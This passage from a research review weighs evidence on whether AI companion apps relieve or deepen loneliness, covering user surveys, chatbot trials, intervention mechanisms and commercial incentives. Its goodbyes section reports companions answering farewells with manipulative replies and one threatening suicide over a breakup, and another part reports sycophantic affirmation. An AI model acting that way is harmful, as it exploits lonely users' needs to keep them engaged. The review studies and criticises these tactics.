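The starting date is also uncertain, because a person's first post in a Replika forum may come well after they start using Replika. Some people may have used it happily for months and joined the forum only when something went wrong. In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly stopped its companions from having erotic conversations, and many users wrote about the change as if they had lost a partner. An increase in grief after such an event would be real, but it would come from losing the companion rather than from having it.

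Another difficulty is that a program decided which posts expressed loneliness. It was trained on annotated posts from a forum for lonely people and was right about 90% of the time in tests. If 20 of every 1,000 posts express loneliness and the program misclassifies 10% of both lonely and other posts, it would correctly flag 18 posts and wrongly flag 98. These false alarms would distort the before-and-after comparison if they became more common after people joined a Replika forum. That could happen because new members start to write about companionship, and a sentence like "my Replika keeps me from feeling lonely" contains most of the words that a program would look for.

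These problems make the size and even the direction of the effect doubtful. Even so, the comparison with ChatGPT users makes it unlikely that a general interest in AI explains the change.

#### What users told interviewers

Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 people for an hour each. They recruited through Reddit and Facebook groups such as "Replika: Romantic Relationships" and chose the participants from 573 responses to get a mix of backgrounds. The participants were moderately lonely, averaging about 6.7 out of 9 on the short UCLA scale.

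Users described relationships that developed in stages, much as human ones do, from trying out the companion to confiding in it and then feeling bonded to it. Many valued having somewhere to speak freely. Some rehearsed difficult conversations with the companion, such as one with a supervisor at work. This resembles the role play in social skills training and could improve their contact with people. Others described relying on the companion too much and withdrawing from people, and some felt stigma about using it.

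Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks a companion's unfailing support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". Eighteen interviews cannot show that this happens in general, but the idea fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found about the effort people expected after talking to an affirming chatbot. Interviews are best suited to suggesting what an experiment should test.

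### How surveys of current users can mislead

Nearly all of these studies recruited current companion users. The Stanford survey and Liu and colleagues both required at least a month of use, so they left out people who gave up after a few days.

Whether this makes companions look better or worse depends on who leaves. Suppose 1,000 people start using an app, and it makes 300 of them less lonely and 200 lonelier. The table shows which of them a researcher would still find using the app six months later in two invented cases. In the first, people leave because the app disappoints them; in the second, because they feel better and no longer need it.

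| Effect of the app | People who started | Still using it if disappointed people leave | Still using it if recovered people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less lonely | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| No change | 500 | 150 | 400 |
| Lonelier | 200 | 20 | 160 |
| **Share of users whom the app made less lonely** | **30%** | **59%** | **10%** |

A survey of current users would make the same app look like a great success if the people it didn't help had quit, and close to a failure if the people it helped had quit. Both probably happen. For example, a survey of current users would miss a student who rehearsed conversations with a character, made two friends and forgot about the app.

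Results also depend on who starts using a companion, since distress may itself lead people to one. Where researchers recruit can affect the results too, because members of a forum called "I Love My Replika" are likely to view Replika favorably.

Self-reports can also overstate or understate a companion's benefits. A user who has spent a year and a good deal of money on a companion has reason to believe that it helps, and Replika's app store reviews have the same weakness. A user who finds the habit embarrassing may play it down or blame it for problems that began earlier. When users are asked about the companion's effects, they have to guess how lonely they would have been without it. If they are asked only how lonely they are, the researcher has to estimate this instead.

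Larger samples would not remove any of these errors. A survey of a million current users would still miss everyone who had left. A better design would survey people on the day they sign up and keep surveying all of them, including those who delete the app in the first week. This would include people who quit because the app disappointed them or because they were no longer lonely, though it would not be a randomised trial, because lonely people would still choose when to sign up.

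## Which intervention mechanisms an AI companion can supply

Older interventions reduce loneliness through several mechanisms, and AI companions can supply some of these mechanisms much better than others. This could explain why people feel relief after a conversation but have not shown a lasting benefit in trials. It also suggests which other designs might work better.

### Feeling heard

Companions are best at making people feel heard, which probably explains why the caring chatbot Jessie relieved momentary loneliness. Feeling heard by a chatbot does not seem to change how lonely people are in general, since two weeks with the supportive chatbot Sam did no more for lasting loneliness than keeping a diary.

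The effort behind a reply may matter as well as its words. Fisher's *The human advantage we're not leveraging* reports that the researchers who tested Sam suggest a student who writes a thoughtful message during exams shows that the friendship is worth their time, while a chatbot can't show this because its time is unlimited. If this is right, making a chatbot's sympathy more eloquent would not help much. A company could make its companion less available, but users would know that the scarcity was artificial.

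### Changing maladaptive thoughts

Suppose Ruth, the office worker from the CBT example, tells a companion on Tuesday evening that her colleagues went to lunch without her. It replies that this sounds hurtful and that she deserves better, and chats with her until bedtime. She feels better but still believes that her colleagues don't want her there, and the companion has agreed with her. Her CBT coach would have asked what else could explain their behaviour and helped her plan to join them on Thursday. That is less comforting, and her colleagues might refuse, but Ruth can't find out whether she is right without asking to join them.

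An affirming chatbot can also make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found this effect after one conversation, in experiments with 2,405 people.

A companion's constant availability could also draw people away from conversations. Ruth left her phone behind when she tested her belief at lunch. A companion on that phone would give her an even stronger reason to look at it when the conversation faltered.

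A chatbot can be designed to act more like the coach. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*, tested one called Psy-Bot on 100 Chinese university students, half of whom used it for seven days while the other half were on a waitlist. Psy-Bot gave students a new module of 20 to 30 minutes each day. They learned to identify and challenge negative thoughts, and the module on adapting to new environments used behavioural experiments and gradual exposure to feared situations. Scripted replies made up 70% of Psy-Bot's responses, and it composed about 10% freely.

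On the 20-item UCLA scale, loneliness fell more in the chatbot group than in the waitlist group, with an effect of −0.60 (95% interval −1.00 to −0.20). Wang and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores, rather than the usual standard deviation of the scores themselves, which makes the effect look larger. If scores a week apart correlate at 0.8, the usual calculation gives an effect of about −0.4, close to the Danish report's average of −0.34 for programmes shorter than four weeks.

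This is the most favourable result for a chatbot on lasting loneliness, but it comes from a small trial with a lenient comparison. The chatbot group started 2.5 points lonelier, so part of its improvement may have been a return to normal. The final questionnaire came on the last day of use, and nobody checked whether the benefit lasted. The trial also can't separate the effect of having users challenge their thoughts from that of the other modules, which covered money worries, mood and anxiety.

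*Digital bridges to social connection* describes a two-week trial that made a stricter comparison, with less encouraging results. The trial gave 68 young Polish adults with mild depression or anxiety either a self-help book or Fido, a chatbot that taught techniques such as recognising distorted thoughts. Fido reduced loneliness little or no more than the book did. The content of CBT may help whether people get it from a chatbot or a book.

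*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellness companion, among students at several universities. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, slightly faster among students with the app (p = 0.038). Their sense of belonging also rose slightly more. The standardised coefficient for loneliness, −0.03, measures the difference in the rate of decline rather than the gap at the end, so it can't be compared directly with the −0.50 benchmark. De Freitas describes what appears to be the same trial, but says that it lasted six weeks and that the control group received no intervention.

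There is more evidence on therapy chatbots and depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* covers 14 studies and finds consistent short-term reductions in depressive symptoms. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* rates the evidence for structured therapy chatbots as stronger than that for open-ended companions, but only for the symptoms the therapy chatbots target. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being rather than loneliness. A loneliness study with the same three groups could show whether therapy techniques add anything to a friendly conversation.

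It is also unclear whether a machine can replace the coach. In the SOLUS-D trial, a human coach roughly doubled the effect of the course. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* reports that a social robot helped people keep to an online course, but that their loneliness had not improved significantly after three sessions. The participants had few problems to begin with, and three sessions is very short for CBT.

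### Practising social skills

A chatbot can play a difficult supervisor ten times in a row, and nobody else sees the user's mistakes. Some Replika users told Yuan and colleagues that they rehearsed conversations this way. De Freitas cites a survey in which 18% of American teenagers used AI companions to practise social interaction.

Ordinary AI companions are too easy to talk to for practising social skills. They don't get bored or offended, and the user rarely needs to ask about them. Someone who practises only with one may learn to talk at length about themselves, which does little to help them make friends. A training chatbot could instead play a stranger who loses interest after a long monologue, then explain what went wrong and let the user try again. That would be closer to the role play and feedback used in social skills training.

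Psy-Bot included some training in communication and assertiveness, but the trial did not test this training separately. De Freitas also considers whether companions act as a "secure base", a relationship that gives people the confidence to explore the world. He finds the evidence for this weaker than the evidence that companions comfort people.

### Giving support as well as receiving it

Li and colleagues suspect that Sam's users missed the chance to help someone. A companion can imitate that chance by asking for advice or claiming to have had a bad day. De Freitas argues that such appeals engage the same motives that lead people to look after each other. Elderly people who have lost relatives or pets may respond especially strongly because they have few others to care for.

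Caring for a chatbot seems unlikely to make people feel that they matter. When a chatbot claims to have had a bad day, users who know the story is invented will know they haven't helped anybody, while those who believe it may feel useful but may also give the chatbot care that a friend or neighbour could have used. De Freitas suggests that this could be one way displacement happens, and researchers could test it by measuring how responsible users feel for their companion. It would be more honest to design companions that help users find someone who needs them, such as a neighbour who cannot carry her shopping.

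### Meeting people and joining a network

An AI companion cannot introduce its user to other friends, as a human friend can, because it has none. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that video calls keep people in touch with those they already know and online groups let them meet others, whereas a chatbot offers conversation with an automated partner. In the trial of the chatbot Sam, a fellow student might have led a participant to join a study session or a volleyball team. Fisher reports that 33% of students kept in touch with their human partner afterwards, compared with 14% who kept chatting with Sam.

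Fisher gives much of the credit to the researchers, who brought the students together and asked them to write every day. Outside a study, lonely people rarely have anyone to do this for them. An app could do some of this by telling users about a nearby choir or, with their consent, pairing them with each other.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes that companions should serve as temporary bridges to human relationships by reminding users of their social successes, encouraging them to contact people they know and suggesting concrete steps. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes a similar proposal for session limits and prompts to see people after an emotional conversation. That proposal is based on experiments in which students read imagined scenarios.

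Badly designed prompts of this kind could do harm. For example, advice to ring a friend is painful for a man whose friends have all died. A company could test the prompts by giving them to a random half of its users, then asking all users a few months later how lonely they are and how many people they have seen.

In the table, "tested" means that a randomised experiment has measured how the mechanism, or a chatbot designed mainly to supply it, affects loneliness. "Indirectly supported" means that the evidence comes from users' accounts or from programmes in which the mechanism was only one part.

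| Mechanism | Can a companion supply it? | Evidence for loneliness | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | Yes | Tested | Relief after a conversation, but no lasting benefit from two weeks with Sam |
| Changing maladaptive thoughts | With another design | Tested | Psy-Bot beat a waitlist; Fido did little or no better than a book |
| Practising social skills | Partly; better with another design | Indirectly supported | Some users rehearse real conversations |
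| Giving support | Only in imitation; another design could direct users to people who need help | Untested | Students gave Sam less support than they gave each other |
| Meeting people and joining a network | Not by itself; another design could arrange introductions | Untested | Proposals for prompts and introductions, but no trial results on loneliness |

### Goodbyes and commercial incentives

A course of CBT ends, and a good therapist hopes the client will no longer need therapy. An AI companion company earns money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so it may lose a customer when a user's social life improves. It could still profit from helping people if they recommended the app, but longer use is easier to measure and brings in money sooner.

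*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave a conversation. Across three datasets, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye clearly signals to the app that the user is about to leave.

In one study, a language model posed as a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium features at the time, so its design may reflect different incentives, though one app is a small sample.

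On several apps, users create the characters, so a character may be possessive because a user wrote it that way. The audit therefore doesn't show that the companies planned these replies. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unclear whether the replies come from developers' instructions or from how the models were trained. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models to win approval in short conversations, which could teach the models to exploit people's need for connection without anyone intending it.

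The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to a goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
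|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to tell | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in role play) | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in messages. The extra conversation lasted 98 seconds instead of 16, which is hardly enough to damage a friendship. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and in a sample of those who replied, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

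More worryingly, the last two columns show that hinting at something more to tell kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. Customers would punish a company for crude tactics, but competition alone is unlikely to remove this one. None of these experiments measured loneliness, and nobody knows how such replies affect someone who gets them every night.

Longer relationships can involve stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Seeming to need care might let users feel useful, but it also makes leaving hard. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who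 had posted about their experiences, so the study shows that such pressure occurs but not how often.

### Whether newer models would do better

Much of the evidence comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Supporters of companions can reasonably argue that today's models are far more capable and that trials of older ones may underestimate them.

Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students' did, but only the students made each other less lonely. If a lack of empathy was not the problem, a more empathetic model will not solve it. Adding memory made no detectable difference in the month-long British trial.

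But Sam was not the best companion possible. According to Fisher, it was instructed not to press students to talk about themselves, and De Freitas notes that it is unclear whether it remembered earlier conversations. Newer models could also help with things that older ones did badly. Psy-Bot relied mostly on scripts, whereas a current model could help Ruth turn her worry about lunch into a prediction, remember it and ask her on Friday how it went. The case for newer models is therefore stronger for therapy and practice than for sympathy, but researchers still need to test it.

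### People who have nobody

For a housebound person with no visitors and no available volunteer, the fair comparison is between an AI companion and no company at all. The trials among students and online workers provide little evidence about that comparison.

There is little evidence on older people. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three randomised trials with 190 participants and finds an effect of −0.67, but the interval is −2.57 to 1.23, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a serious harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes two studies of older people who lived alone. Among 291 smart speaker users, those who used the device often were less lonely two months later, but people chose how often to use it. In a 12-week study of 50 people with chronic pain, loneliness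 fell significantly in the group with an enhanced voice assistant routine, but the other group also had a voice assistant. Neither study therefore shows how much lonelier people would have been without one.

The argument from isolation also applies to fewer people than it may seem. Ruth eats alone, but she has colleagues a few metres away. Her alternative to a companion is asking them about lunch, which she has not yet dared to do. Even when a housebound person has no alternative, that is partly the result of other people's choices, because a charity could recruit another volunteer. If a council cancelled its befriending scheme because companions are cheaper, it would be fair to compare the companion with the visitor it replaced.

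A trial could settle part of this by recruiting lonely people from the waitlist for a befriending service and giving half of them an AI companion while they wait. No participant would lose a human visitor, and the result would apply to the people for whom the argument is strongest.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) argues that isolated people may gain least from AI companions. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes the paper as a framework based on existing studies, not a new trial. People with strong relationships tend to use a companion as an addition to them, for example to rehearse a hard conversation, while people without such relationships are more likely to use it as a substitute. Those who use it as a substitute may then lose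 social skills through lack of practice, while the companies keep them as customers.

There is a precedent in a 2002 study by the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues, who reported that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little. They called this the "rich get richer" model. SmarterArticles points out that lonely people on the early internet were at least talking to other people. Kraut's team also found that the harm they had seen in an earlier group of users had largely disappeared at follow-up, which is a reason to avoid hasty conclusions.

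The evidence on chatbots is mixed. Among the Chinese students in Hu's three-wave survey, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness only for those with good support from people, which fits the theory. In the Stanford survey of Character.AI users, however, intensive use was associated with higher well-being most clearly among people with few close friends. In the Psy-Bot trial, loneliness fell more among students under high financial stress, which also runs against the theory. But that difference was not significant in the full analysis (p = 0.10), and these students may have had more room to improve.

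The theory combines two claims that need separate tests. One is that companions make isolated people lonelier. The other is that companions help everyone but help well-connected people more, which would widen the gap in loneliness without making anyone worse off. In that case, taking the companions away would not help isolated people. A trial would need to recruit enough isolated and well-connected people to tell these cases apart.

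The paper recommends limits on manipulative features, age-appropriate design, compulsory procedures for users in crisis and support for real-world connection. The case for limiting manipulative responses to goodbyes holds even if part of the theory is wrong. A person with an empty evening has less reason to resist a companion's plea to stay than someone on the way to dinner with friends.

### Small effects across millions of users

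According to Singapore Management University, Replika claims more than 42 million users and Character.AI reportedly has 20 million a month. With that many users, even a small benefit could matter. An average improvement of half a point on the UCLA Loneliness Scale might mean a trivial change for everyone, or a five-point improvement for one user in ten and no change for the rest. The second outcome would be worth having, especially from a free app.

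The same multiplication applies to harm, which may reach more people. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. Suppose that 5 of every 100 daily AI users seek company from it and become three points less lonely, while everyday use makes all 100 one point lonelier by replacing small contacts with people:

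total benefit = 5 × 3 = 15 points

total harm = 100 × 1 = 100 points

The three-point benefit is an assumption, and the one-point harm comes from a single experiment whose result was barely significant. If the true harm were a tenth of a point, the total benefit would exceed the total harm. The calculation also covers AI use as a whole, so it doesn't show that an app used only by lonely people is harmful overall.

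The main question about such an app is whether its average effect is a small benefit or a small harm, and most trials are too small to tell. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 people in each group if researchers compared only final scores. Few universities could afford a trial that large, but a company with millions of users could offer a new feature to a random half of 12,600 volunteers and ask all of them the UCLA loneliness questions six months later.
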